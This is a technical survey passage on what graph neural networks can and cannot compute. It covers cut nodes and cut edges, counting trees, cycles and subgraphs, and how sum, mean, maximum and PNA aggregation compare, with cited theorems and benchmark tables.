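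Garg and colleagues also examined networks that receive more local information. One of them, CPNGNN, numbers the edges at each node and sends these numbers with the messages. It can separate the hexagon from the triangles under some numberings but not under others, and nothing in the graph determines which numbering to use. Two squares and an octagon can also be numbered so that CPNGNN fails to separate them. Garg and colleagues proved that, under some numberings, CPNGNN cannot determine any of the cycle properties in the table, the diameter, or whether the graph contains a clique of $k$ nodes, all neighbours of one another.

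DimeNet, a network for molecules, also receives the lengths of the edges and the angles between them. It separates two squares from a flat octagon, because the angles differ. But a ring of eight nodes can also run along the edges of a cube through all eight corners. Its edges have equal lengths and meet at right angles, as in a square. If messages travel only along the edges, DimeNet gives this ring the same output as two squares, so it cannot determine girth, longest cycle, diameter or number of cycles either. The difference appears only in the angle between the planes spanned by successive pairs of edges, and Garg and colleagues proposed a network that uses this angle.

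These proofs all concern the worst case. A network trained to recognise connected graphs can still score well if graph sizes and node degrees happen to predict connectivity in the data.

### Cut nodes and cut edges

A cut node or cut edge of a graph is one whose removal increases the number of connected pieces. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity*, used these to test graph networks because they matter in practice and can be computed quickly. For example, chemical reactions usually break a molecule at its cut edges. A depth-first search that finds all cut nodes and cut edges takes time proportional to $n + m$, as does one layer of message passing.

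Message passing cannot reliably identify cut nodes or cut edges, as decalin and bicyclopentyl show. In bicyclopentyl, the bond between the two rings is a cut edge, and the two junction carbons it joins are cut nodes. Decalin has no cut edges or cut nodes. Yet the junction carbons of both molecules have the same colour in every round, so a network that labels those of bicyclopentyl as cut nodes will wrongly label those of decalin as cut nodes too.

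More surprisingly, several architectures designed to go beyond colour refinement fail as well. Zhang, Luo and colleagues proved this for three of them:

- GSN, which adds to each node's features the number of times that chosen patterns, such as small rings, occur around it;
- CWN, which passes messages between rings and cliques as well as between nodes;
- GraphSNN, which weights messages by how the neighbourhoods of the two nodes overlap.

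None of them can even decide whether a graph has a cut node or a cut edge. GSN separates decalin from bicyclopentyl if its list of patterns includes the ring of five, but for any fixed list there are similar pairs with larger rings that it cannot separate. For example, if no pattern has more than eight nodes, two ten-membered rings that share an edge get the same counts as two nine-membered rings joined by an edge. Both graphs have 18 nodes, and every ring in them has more nodes than any pattern. The theorem covers every finite list of connected patterns, and the size of the graphs it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the largest pattern.

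The exception was ESAN, which makes one copy of the graph for each node, marks that node in its copy, and lets the copies exchange information. The proof that ESAN identifies cut nodes and cut edges showed that the marks convey distances between nodes, information that colour refinement lacks. But ESAN takes $n$ times as much computation as plain message passing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore put the distances directly into the colouring rule:

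$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\,\{\!\!\{\, (d(v,u),\ c^{(t)}(u)) : u \in V \,\}\!\!\}.$$

Each node now collects the colours of all nodes in the graph, together with its distance $d(v,u)$ from each. With shortest-path distances, one round separates the hexagon from the triangles, because a hexagon node has the distances 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and a triangle node has 0, 1, 1 and three infinite ones. One round also separates the two molecules. The junction carbons have the same list of distances in both, but a carbon next to a junction has one carbon at distance 4 in decalin and two in bicyclopentyl.

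Zhang, Luo and colleagues proved that this rule with shortest-path distances identifies every cut edge. It does not always identify cut nodes, so for these they used the resistance distance, which is the electrical resistance between two nodes when every edge is a one-ohm resistor. Neighbours in a triangle are 2/3 of an ohm apart, since the current can take a path of one edge or a path of two, and neighbours in a hexagon are 5/6 of an ohm apart.

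Resistance distance is useful for finding cut nodes because the resistance from $u$ to $w$ equals the resistance from $u$ to $v$ plus that from $v$ to $w$ exactly when every path from $u$ to $w$ passes through $v$. For shortest-path distance, the same equality holds if even one shortest path from $u$ to $w$ passes through $v$. A network given both distances can solve all the biconnectivity problems considered. Each round then takes time proportional to $n^2$, and computing the resistances beforehand takes time up to order $n^3$.

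They tested the theory on a data set of deliberately hard graphs, including their own counterexamples and regular graphs with cut nodes or cut edges. A prediction counted as correct only if the model found every cut node, or every cut edge, in the graph. Graphormer, in the table below, is a transformer for graphs that adds a term for shortest-path distance to its attention scores. Their own model, Graphormer-GD, also multiplies the attention weights by a learned function of that distance.

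| Model | Cut nodes | Cut edges |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 51.5% | 62.4% |
| GAT | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| GIN | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| GSN | 60.1% | 70.7% |
| Graphormer | 76.4% | 84.5% |
| Graphormer-GD, shortest paths only | 83.3% | 100% |
| Graphormer-GD, both distances | 100% | 100% |

The pattern closely matches the theorems, including the failure of shortest paths on cut nodes. The graphs were chosen to be hard, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a plain network would miss a cut edge in an ordinary molecule.

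### Counting trees, and why triangles are harder

Many graph problems amount to counting small patterns, such as the functional groups in a molecule. There are three common ways to count them. A homomorphism count allows different nodes of the pattern to map to the same node of the graph. A subgraph count requires them to map to different nodes. An induced subgraph count also requires that the chosen nodes have no edges between them beyond those of the pattern. A triangle contains three two-edge paths as subgraphs but none as induced subgraphs, because the third edge joins the endpoints of each path.

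The formula of the previous section counts the homomorphisms from any tree by passing messages from the leaves to the root. For the path of two edges, rooted at its middle node, $d_v^2$ homomorphisms map the root to node $v$. One layer sums a 1 from every neighbour to get $d_v$, its update function squares it, and a sum readout adds the squares. On graphs of bounded degree, a ReLU network can compute the square exactly, since only finitely many degrees occur. The hexagon and the two triangles both have six nodes of degree 2, so both give $6 \cdot 4 = 24$. A taller tree needs one layer for each level below the root.

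The procedure fails when the pattern is a triangle. After choosing $v$ and a neighbour $u$, it needs a third node adjacent to both, but $u$ sends the same information to all its neighbours and keeps no separate record for $v$. Each triangle has six homomorphisms into itself, so the counts are 0 for the hexagon and 12 for the two triangles, and no message-passing network can produce both numbers.

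*Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (Dell, Grohe and Rattan, 2018), which proved the equivalence between colour refinement and tree counts, also considered other families of patterns. Homomorphisms from a path are walks through the graph, and message passing can count these. Homomorphisms from a cycle are closed walks, which end where they began. The numbers of closed walks of every length determine the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, and vice versa. The hexagon has the eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2, and the two triangles have 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1. The sums of their cubes are 0 and 12, which are the numbers of homomorphisms from a triangle to each graph. Since a message-passing network cannot distinguish these two graphs, it cannot compute the eigenvalues of its input graph.

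*Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2024) uses homomorphism counts to measure what a type of network can distinguish. It assigns each type a family of patterns such that the network type fails to separate two graphs exactly when the graphs have equal homomorphism counts for every pattern in the family. The family is as large as possible, since for each pattern outside it, the network type fails to separate some pair of graphs with different homomorphism counts for that pattern.

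For message-passing networks, the family consists of all forests. The theorem of Dell and colleagues already covers the first property, and the second is new. Two architectures can be compared through their families. If one family strictly contains the other, its architecture is strictly more powerful, and the extra patterns show what it gains. For networks that run on one marked copy of the graph per node, without exchange between the copies, the family consists of all patterns that become forests when one node is removed, which includes every cycle.

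### From homomorphisms to subgraphs

In practice people usually want subgraph counts. One can compute these from homomorphism counts by correcting for maps that fold the pattern onto itself. The two-edge path can fold in only one way, with both ends on the same node, which leaves a single edge. Each unfolded copy of the path accounts for two homomorphisms, one in each direction, so

$$\mathrm{sub}(\text{path}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hom(\text{path}) - \hom(\text{edge})\big).$$

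The hexagon and the triangles each have $(24 - 12)/2 = 6$ two-edge paths. Both patterns on the right are trees, so a message-passing network can count two-edge paths.

A path of three edges can also fold into a triangle when its two ends meet. The hexagon and the pair of triangles each have 48 walks of three edges. In the hexagon, 12 of these walks visit four different nodes, which makes six paths. In the two triangles, the corresponding 12 walks go once around a triangle and return to their start, so there are no paths of three edges. A message-passing network can compute the total of 48 but cannot tell the walks that are paths from those that close a triangle.

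Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018) used this relation between the two kinds of count, which goes back to Lovász, in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*. The relation implies that any network type can count a pattern as a subgraph if every folded form of the pattern belongs to that network type's family. Zhang, Gai and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary. For message passing, every folded form must be a forest. A star (a centre with any number of leaves) meets the condition because it folds only onto smaller stars. Any other tree fails because it contains a path of three edges, which can fold into a triangle, and a pattern with a cycle fails because it is not a forest itself. Among patterns without isolated nodes, only the stars and the pair of disjoint edges meet the condition.

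The condition also limits stronger networks. Networks that run on marked copies of the graph can count homomorphisms from every cycle, but they can count cycles as subgraphs only up to seven nodes, because merging nodes of a longer cycle can produce a pattern whose homomorphisms they cannot count.

Induced counts are harder still. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) proves that message-passing networks cannot compute the induced count of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. Crossed copies give a short proof. If the pattern is a clique, two copies of it contain the pattern twice, and the crossed copies do not contain it at all. If the pattern is not a clique, it has two nodes $u$ and $v$ with no edge between them. We add that edge and make two copies, neither of which contains the pattern because each has an extra edge. After crossing,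 the extra edges run between the copies, and each copy is again an induced instance of the pattern.

*Motif estimation* means estimating how often small patterns occur in a network. *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) states the limit without requiring the pattern to be connected. The hexagon and the triangles are enough to prove the limit for patterns of three nodes. The 20 ways to choose three of the six nodes divide by the number of edges among the chosen nodes, from zero to three, as follows.

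| Edges among the three nodes | Hexagon | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| One | 12 | 18 |
| Two (a path) | 6 | 0 |
| Three (a triangle) | 0 | 2 |

All four counts differ.

Chen, Villar and colleagues also proved that message-passing networks can count stars when nodes and edges have features. In an experiment, they trained networks to count triangles and three-leaf stars in random graphs. They divided the squared error by the variance of the true counts, so always predicting the average would score about 1. The best of five runs of GIN scored 0.00016 on stars and 0.12 on triangles. The triangle score is still far below 1, probably because denser random graphs have more triangles and a network can measure density.

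On random regular graphs, GIN had an error of 0.0004 when counting stars and 0.47 when counting triangles. A network without node features can learn only the size and degree of a regular graph, so any accuracy on triangles must have come from those two numbers. GCN did badly even on stars, with an error of 0.44 on the first set of graphs and 2.6 on the regular ones. The theorem about stars shows only that some message-passing network can count them, and GCN's scaling by degree discards much of the information needed to do so.

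Zhang, Gai and colleagues ran a similar test on cycles, giving all models about the same size and training budget. The numbers are normalised mean absolute errors.

| Cycle length | Message passing | Marked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.358 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.146 | 0.046 |

The theorem shows that message passing cannot count cycles of any of the four lengths, yet the error falls by more than half from triangles to hexagons. Such an impossibility result does not predict how large the error will be on a given collection of graphs.

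### Families of graphs on which more is possible

A theorem that rules out a count on all graphs may not apply to the graphs at hand. The three-edge path is a simple case. To count such paths, pick the middle edge $u$–$v$ and then one further neighbour at each end. This gives $(d_u - 1)(d_v - 1)$ choices, but a choice that uses the same node at both ends produces a triangle instead of a path. Each triangle arises three times, once for each of its edges, so

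$$\mathrm{sub}(\text{three-edge path}) = \sum_{uv \in E} (d_u - 1)(d_v - 1) \;-\; 3 \cdot \mathrm{sub}(\text{triangle}).$$

The hexagon gives $6 - 0 = 6$ and the two triangles give $6 - 6 = 0$. Two layers and a readout can compute the first term. On graphs without triangles, including all bipartite graphs, the second term is zero, so message passing can count three-edge paths. On trees of bounded size it can count any pattern, because colour refinement separates all non-isomorphic trees.

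Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks for Graphs with Bounded Cycles*, extended the result about trees to graphs with short cycles, using a stronger network. Each node takes as input the whole subgraph within $k$ steps of it, including the edges among the other nodes. For $k = 1$, such networks separate all non-isomorphic connected graphs whose cycles have length at most 3. For larger $k$, the maximum cycle length is $2k+1$, under an additional condition on the graphs. This limit is nearly sharp, because the networks fail to separate two cycles of length $2k+2$ from one of length $4k+4$ (for $k = 2$, two 6-cycles from one 12-cycle).

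Other work studies counting labelled nodes instead of patterns. *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin, 2026) shows that networks that take the mean over both neighbours and the whole graph can check polynomial conditions on graph-wide counts if one node carries a unique mark. An example of such a condition is $r^2 \le b$, where $r$ and $b$ are the numbers of red and blue nodes.

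A global mean yields only the fraction $r/n$ of red nodes, not their count $r$, but a network can multiply such fractions because they never exceed 1. One global mean gives every node the value $x = r/n$. Each node then computes $\max(0,\, x + \ell - 1)$, where $\ell$ is 1 for red nodes and 0 for the rest, so red nodes keep $x$ and all others drop to 0. A second global mean yields $r^2/n^2$. The marked node supplies the fraction $1/n$, and the same steps give $(b/n)(1/n) = b/n^2$. The network can then compare the two results. With sums in place of means, $x$ would be the count $r$, and no fixed threshold could reduce it to 0 at the other nodes on graphs of every size. The drawback of means is that the two results may differ by as little as $1/n^2$.

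Conditions on the neighbours of a single node require more. The node must carry the unique mark and count as its own neighbour, and either the network must also be able to use sums or maxima, or the graph must be regular. Regularity hides patterns from message passing, but it helps here because the mean then divides the counts at every node by the same number. For nested conditions, such as "the square of the number of neighbours that themselves have more red than blue neighbours", Sälzer and colleagues needed graphs with a tree-like structure.

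## Sum, mean, maximum and combinations of them

A message-passing network reaches the limit set by colour refinement only if its aggregation gives different neighbourhoods different vectors. Sum, mean and maximum, the three common choices, can each give the same vector to neighbourhoods that colour refinement distinguishes. The table shows some examples in which each neighbour has one of two features, $a$ and $b$, written as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

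| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| {a, a, b} | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1) |
| {a, a, b, b} | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

The sum records how many neighbours have each feature. The mean keeps only the proportions, so it is the same for {a, b} and {a, a, b, b}. The maximum keeps only which features occur, so it is the same for {a, b}, {a, a, b} and {a, a, b, b}.

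As Navuluru and colleagues note, no other choice of vectors for $a$ and $b$ lets the mean or maximum distinguish $\{a, b\}$ from $\{a, a, b, b\}$. Whatever the encoding $f$, the average of $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ equals the average of $f(a), f(a), f(b), f(b)$, and repeating a value never changes a maximum. Xu and colleagues proved that, for multisets of bounded size with features from a countable set, a suitable encoding makes the mean determine the proportion of each feature and the maximum determine which features are present.

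If a network ignores bond types, mean and maximum aggregation cannot distinguish the carbon atom in carbon monoxide from the one in carbon dioxide. The carbon's neighbours are {O} in the first molecule and {O, O} in the second, and every oxygen atom has the neighbours {C}. The two carbons therefore have equal vectors after every layer, as do all the oxygens, so only the readout can separate the molecules.

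The mean and maximum lose the most information in graphs without node features. If all nodes start with the same vector, they all send the same message, and the mean or maximum of identical messages is that message. All nodes except isolated ones therefore keep equal vectors through every layer, whatever the graph's structure. If the input includes each node's degree, a network can multiply the mean by the degree to recover the sum, but it cannot recover the sum from the maximum and the degree.

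When neighbours rarely share a feature, however, the mean is as good as the sum. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason mean aggregation works well for tasks such as sorting articles by subject, where each node has rich features.

### Codes that make sums injective

The sums in the table lose no information because each feature has its own coordinate, but summing plain numbers can lose information. For example, the neighbourhoods {1, 3} and {2, 2} both have sum 4 and mean 2, although their maximums are 3 and 2.

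The sets {1, 3} and {2, 2} have the same sum, but encoding each feature before adding can separate them. If the codes for 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 10 and 100, then {1, 3} gives 101 and {2, 2} gives 20. Each decimal digit of the sum counts the neighbours with one feature. This works for up to nine neighbours, but ten neighbours with feature 1 would give 10, the same as a single neighbour with feature 2.

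Xu and colleagues turned this into a lemma. If the features come from a countable set $\mathcal{X}$, there is an encoding $f$ such that the sum

$$h(X) = \sum_{x \in X} f(x)$$

is different for every multiset $X$ of bounded size. Moreover, every function $g$ of such multisets can be written as $g(X) = \varphi\big(\sum_{x \in X} f(x)\big)$ for some function $\varphi$.

To prove this, let $Z(x) = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ number the possible features, let $N$ be an integer larger than the size of any neighbourhood, and let $f(x) = N^{-Z(x)}$. When the sum of $f$ over a neighbourhood is written in base $N$, its $Z(x)$-th digit after the point is the number of neighbours with feature $x$. The negative powers keep every sum below 1, even when there are infinitely many possible features. Since the digits determine the multiset $X$, $\varphi$ can map the sum to $g(X)$.

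In practice, $f$ is a trained feed-forward network, and it needs more than one layer. Xu and colleagues show that a single ReLU layer without constant terms cannot distinguish the neighbourhoods {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3}. Because all these numbers are positive, each unit either multiplies them all by the same weight or returns 0 for all of them. The total then depends only on the sum of the numbers, which is 5 in both cases. Adding a constant term distinguishes this pair, since $\max(0, x-1)$ gives totals of 0 and 3, but a single layer still cannot approximate every function of a multiset.

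The lemma guarantees that a code exists, but a computer may not be able to use it. With base 10, the twentieth feature has the code $10^{-20}$, and adding that to 0.1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, leaves 0.1 unchanged. Giving each feature its own coordinate avoids the problem, but the vectors then grow with the number of features.

### The first experiments

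In 2018 Xu and colleagues compared the aggregations on nine collections of graphs, using similar five-layer networks. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for six of the collections. In the two Reddit collections, each graph is a discussion thread with users as nodes and replies as edges. The task is to name the community the thread comes from. COLLAB contains the collaboration networks of researchers in three fields of physics, and the other three collections contain molecules labelled by a biological effect. Maximum aggregation ran out of memory on the Reddit collections and COLLAB.

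| Collection (graphs, classes) | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, binary (2,000, 2) | 92.4 | 50.0 | – |
| Reddit, five communities (5,000, 5) | 57.5 | 20.0 | – |
| COLLAB (5,000, 3) | 80.2 | 79.2 | – |
| MUTAG (188, 2) | 89.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| NCI1 (4,110, 2) | 82.7 | 80.9 | 77.8 |
| PTC (344, 2) | 64.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 |

On the Reddit datasets, mean aggregation was exactly as accurate as guessing. All nodes started with the same feature, so their vectors stayed equal. The readout was also a mean, so every thread received the same output.

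Xu and colleagues then supplied the node degrees as features, and the scores rose to 71.2% and 41.3%. With the degrees, the network could in principle have recovered the sums, so the remaining gap of some 20 points on the binary task reflects a failure of training rather than a limit on what the architecture can represent.

Elsewhere the differences were small. On PTC the mean did slightly better than the sum, but accuracies there varied by about seven percentage points between test splits. Xu and colleagues also chose when to stop training by the accuracy on the same splits they reported, which inflates the results for all the networks. The clearest support for the theory came from the training data, which the networks with sums fitted almost perfectly, while those with means or maxima often fell well short. But a classifier that used only the counts of colours from colour refinement scored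 86.0% on NCI1, higher than any of the networks.

### Real-valued features

The lemma on sums covers countable features, but distances and electric charges vary continuously, and so do the vectors inside a network that receives them. Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*. They define an aggregator as a continuous function that maps a multiset to one real number, and prove that distinguishing all multisets of $n$ real numbers requires at least $n$ aggregators.

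For $n = 2$, the sum alone fails, as {1, 3} and {2, 2} show. The sum $s = x + y$ and the sum of squares $q = x^2 + y^2$ together are enough, because $(x-y)^2 = 2q - s^2$ and the two numbers are therefore

$$\frac{s \pm \sqrt{2q - s^2}}{2}.$$

For {1, 3}, $s = 4$ and $q = 10$, which gives $(4 \pm 2)/2$, or 3 and 1. For {2, 2}, $s = 4$ and $q = 8$, so the square root is 0 and both numbers are 2.

No single continuous aggregator could replace the two. A pair of different numbers, written in increasing order, is a point $(x, y)$ in the region $x < y$ of the plane. As a point moves halfway round a circle inside this region, it changes places with the opposite point, so the difference between the aggregator's values at the two points changes sign. Since the aggregator is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere on the way, and there two different pairs have the same value. For example,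 the sum has the same value at $(1, 7)$ and $(3, 5)$, which are opposite points on a circle around $(2, 6)$.

Multisets of $n$ numbers, written in sorted order, fill an $n$-dimensional region, which contains a sphere of dimension $n-1$. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, for any $n-1$ continuous functions on this sphere, there are two opposite points at which each function takes the same value. So $n-1$ continuous aggregators cannot distinguish all multisets of $n$ numbers. $n$ aggregators are enough, for instance the $n$ elements in sorted order or the sums of the first $n$ powers.

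The theorem sets a minimum length for the aggregated vector but does not require different kinds of aggregation, since a sum of the encoded vectors $(x, x^2, \dots, x^n)$ already counts as $n$ aggregators. Corso and colleagues conclude that networks should combine several kinds. Different kinds matter when the messages are linear functions of the features, as in their own layers. Sums of linear functions depend only on the sum of the features and the number of neighbours, however many functions are used, whereas a maximum or a standard deviation adds new information.

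One can object that computers store numbers with finite precision, so the possible features are finite in number and the lemma on sums applies after all. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (2026) makes the related point that the theorem depends on continuity, and that discontinuous functions can pack a whole neighbourhood into one number without loss. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which one can recover both numbers.

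Such packing saves little space. There are about $2^{32n}/n!$ multisets of $n$ 32-bit numbers, so giving each multiset a different code takes about $32n - \log_2 n!$ bits. For ten neighbours that is 298 bits, which still requires ten 32-bit numbers. A small error in the input can also change a packed code a lot. If a measurement error turns 0.20 into 0.19, the interleaved code with 0.34 jumps from 0.2304 to 0.1394. Corso and colleagues require continuity so that small changes in the input cause small changes in the output.

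A continuous aggregation can still behave badly. Sverdlov points out that sums can separate multisets but badly distort the distances between them. With the pair of sums above, moving from {1, 1} to {0.99, 1.01} shifts each number by 0.01, but $s$ stays the same and $q$ grows by only 0.0002. Halving the shift divides the change in $q$ by four. Later layers have to work with these tiny differences, and Sverdlov suggests that repeating this compression over many layers may be one way deep networks lose information.

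### PNA and its benchmark

Corso and colleagues built their conclusion into a layer called principal neighbourhood aggregation, or PNA. It computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the minimum of the messages. None of the four reveals how many neighbours there are, so the layer uses each in three versions: unchanged, multiplied by a factor that grows with the degree $d$, and divided by that factor. The factor is

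$$S(d) = \frac{\log(d+1)}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the average of $\log(d+1)$ over the training set. A linear map then reduces the twelve results and the node's own vector to the original length.

A sum is the mean multiplied by $d$, so it fits the same pattern with a linear factor. Corso and colleagues proved that on countable features a mean multiplied by any injective function of the degree can separate all multisets of bounded size, just as a sum can. They preferred the logarithm because linear factors compound faster over layers. If $\delta = \log 4$, which corresponds to typical nodes with three neighbours, then in a part of the graph where nodes have 15 neighbours the logarithmic factor is 2 and the linear factor is 5. Over ten layers these become about a thousand and about ten million.

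To test the layer, they generated random graphs of 15 to 50 nodes, including trees, grids, stars and lines, and trained each network on six tasks at once. For each node, the network predicts the distance from a marked node, the largest distance to any other node, and a linear function of the node's own features and its neighbours' features (the graph Laplacian). For the whole graph, it predicts whether the graph is connected, its diameter, and its spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix.

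No message-passing network can decide connectivity or compute the diameter on plain graphs, as the hexagon and the two triangles show. In the benchmark, however, every node received a random number between 0 and 1, which in effect identifies it. A network can then test connectivity by letting each node repeatedly take the largest number in its neighbourhood and checking at the end whether all nodes hold the same number. The benchmark therefore measures how well a layer learns such procedures, and its scores do not contradict the impossibility results.

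*Building powerful and equivariant graph neural networks with structural message-passing* (2020) and *Learning Aggregation Functions* (2020) reprint the scores for the separate tasks. The scores are base-10 logarithms of the mean squared error, so lower is better and a difference of 1 means a tenfold difference in error.

| Layer | Connectivity | Diameter | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
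| GCN | −1.69 | −2.14 | −2.04 |
| GIN | −1.61 | −2.17 | −1.99 |
| GAT | −2.44 | −2.40 | −2.26 |
| General message passing, sum | −2.54 | −2.67 | −2.53 |
| PNA without degree factors | −2.61 | −2.82 | −2.77 |
| PNA | −2.61 | −3.04 | −3.13 |

GIN, the layer designed to reach the limit of colour refinement, came last on average. Its squared error on connectivity was ten times that of PNA. The more general layer that also uses a sum came closer to PNA, with an error about 17% larger on connectivity and a little more than twice as large on the diameter. PNA's biggest advantage was on the Laplacian task, where the error was 15 times smaller. The degree factors made no difference to connectivity.

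PNA has about 15% more parameters than that layer, but size does not explain the result, because the other networks' scores got worse when Corso and colleagues enlarged them beyond PNA's parameter count. The architecture around the layer matters more. The main experiments repeated one layer $n/2$ times on a graph of $n$ nodes. In a conventional network with eight separate layers, the sum averaged −2.78 and PNA −2.97, so the ratio of their errors shrank from about 4 to about 1.5.

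PNA scored worst on graphs close to a line (−2.37). Information takes $n-1$ rounds to cross a line of $n$ nodes, and the network ran only half as many. Corso and colleagues also tried versions with more statistical moments (mean, standard deviation, skewness and so on). They found that performance stopped improving at about three moments, and that networks with more were harder to train and overfitted.

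On ZINC, a collection of molecules, PNA's mean absolute error in 2020 was 0.320, against 0.381 for general message passing with a sum, 0.408 for GIN and 0.468 for general message passing with a maximum. On images converted to graphs, the degree factors had no use because every node has eight neighbours, and the maximum was more accurate than the sum, with 69.7% against 65.4% on CIFAR10. *Learning Aggregation Functions* replaced PNA's fixed list with 100 aggregation units whose form is learned in training. This model was competitive on the six tasks and better than PNA on the spectral radius.

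### Whether a sum is enough

In theory, though, the sum long seemed to be enough. Grohe wrote in 2021 that summation is more expressive than maximum or mean and sufficient for the full power of these networks, at least from the perspective of his survey. Vasileiou and colleagues still assume sums without loss of generality for neighbourhoods of a fixed size.

Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023), in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, asked whether, for any network that aggregates by means or maxima and any $\varepsilon > 0$, one fixed ReLU network that aggregates only by sums can approximate the first network's output to within $\varepsilon$ on graphs of every size.

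A layer that sums the neighbours' values cannot always compute what a layer that takes their mean or maximum can. In a star whose centre has the value 0 and whose $k$ leaves all have the value $c$, one layer with a mean or a maximum gives the centre exactly $c$. One layer with a sum gives it $kc$, which is 6 both for two leaves of value 3 and for three leaves of value 2, so $c$ cannot be recovered from the sum alone.

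More layers do not help. As long as the same ReLU units are active, every value in the network is a polynomial in $k$ and $c$. A leaf's polynomial can contain $c$ without a factor of $k$, but $c$ reaches the centre only through a sum over $k$ equal leaves, which multiplies it by $k$. By induction over the layers, every term of the centre's polynomial has at least as high a power of $k$ as of $c$. For a fixed $c$, such a polynomial either grows without bound as $k$ grows or equals its constant term, which does not depend on $c$.

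A fixed network has finitely many patterns of active units, and so finitely many polynomials. For any $c$ that exceeds all their constant terms by more than $\varepsilon$, the centre's output differs from $c$ by more than $\varepsilon$ once $k$ is large enough, whichever polynomial applies.

This construction uses unboundedly large features, but a similar one works on graphs without features. A centre is adjacent to $k$ middle nodes, each of which is adjacent to the same $c$ outer nodes, and the target value at the centre is again $c$. A sum layer gives every middle node its degree, $c + 1$, and a mean layer passes that number to the centre. Rosenbluth and colleagues proved that sums alone cannot approximate this function either. Networks with both kinds of layer are therefore strictly stronger than networks with sums only, even on graphs without features.

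Mean and maximum aggregation also have limits. On a star without features, a network that uses only means or only maxima gives the centre a bounded value however many leaves there are, so it cannot count the leaves. Now suppose $k$ leaves have the value 0 and one more leaf has the value $b$, which is 0 or 1. The maximum over the leaves is $b$ and the mean is $b/(k+1)$. Networks with means cannot approximate the maximum, because the difference between the means for $b=0$ and $b=1$ tends to 0 as $k$ grows. Networks with maxima cannot approximate the mean, because the maximum does not depend on $k$.

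If the features stay within a fixed range such as 0 to 1, the sum can approximate both the mean and the maximum. For the mean, the network uses the thresholds $t = 0, \varepsilon, 2\varepsilon, \dots$ up to 1. For each threshold, it sums $x_u - t$ over the neighbours $u$. The result is positive exactly when the mean exceeds $t$, and it is at least $\varepsilon$ if the mean exceeds $t$ by $\varepsilon$, whatever the number of neighbours. The network then divides each result by $\varepsilon$, clips it to between 0 and 1, adds up the clipped values over the thresholds and multiplies the total by $\varepsilon$. This gives the mean to within $\varepsilon$. For the maximum, the network also divides and clips each neighbour's term before summing.

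One such layer takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ units. Errors grow from layer to layer, so Rosenbluth and colleagues' bound on the size needed to imitate a whole network increases exponentially with the network's depth.

They also trained networks on the two unbounded tasks, with $k$ and $c$ up to 100, and tested them on values up to 1,000. On the star with features, the mean had relative errors below 0.0001. The sum had a relative error of about 1 for 500 leaves and a higher one for 1,000, which is no better than always answering 0. On the task without features, the combination of sum and mean had a relative error of about 0.1 at $k = 500$. This is far lower than with the sum alone, although the network could represent the exact solution.

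Combining aggregations has limits too. On a featureless star with $k$ leaves, any fixed network built from sums, means and maxima computes a function of $k$ made of finitely many polynomial pieces, so it cannot approximate $\sqrt{k}$ for all $k$. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same behaviour on stars to show that a network with sums cannot recognise nodes of even degree. The theorem of Rosenbluth and colleagues covers every aggregation that turns $b$ copies of a number $x$ into a polynomial in $x$ or in $bx$, but not PNA's logarithmic factors.

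### Which aggregation is strongest

The results change again for yes-or-no questions about a node when the update functions need not be neural networks. Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, allow any function in the update and the final decision, and assume that nodes carry only finitely many different features. For single networks that must be right on graphs of every size, they find that arbitrary aggregation is strictly stronger than sum, sum is strictly stronger than mean, and mean is strictly stronger than maximum.

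Sum can imitate mean if each message carries an additional 1. The node then receives both the total and the number of neighbours, and the update divides the total by that number. This is compatible with the result of Rosenbluth and colleagues because ReLU networks cannot carry out this division over an unbounded range. Mean cannot imitate sum, because only sum can determine whether a node has at least $k$ neighbours. A mean network gives the same answer on a complete graph of $k$ nodes and on one of $k+1$.

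Mean can imitate maximum if messages use a thermometer code, which writes level k as k ones followed by zeros. With levels 1 to 4, level 1 becomes 1000 and level 3 becomes 1110. Neighbours with levels 1, 1 and 3 then have the mean (1, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Replacing every positive entry by 1 gives 1110, the code for level 3, which is the maximum. Maximum cannot imitate mean, since it cannot decide whether at least half of a node's neighbours have some feature.

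Sum aggregation is weaker than arbitrary aggregation because the lemma on sums holds only for neighbourhoods of bounded size. The base of the code must exceed the number of neighbours, and a sender has no access to the number of messages the receiver will add up. No network with sums can decide whether a node has a neighbour of higher degree. If each layer also sums over the whole graph, every node can compute the number of nodes $n$, the base $n + 1$ is always large enough, and sums become as strong as any aggregation. The numbers involved are enormous, because the update has to compute powers of $n+1$ with these codes as exponents.

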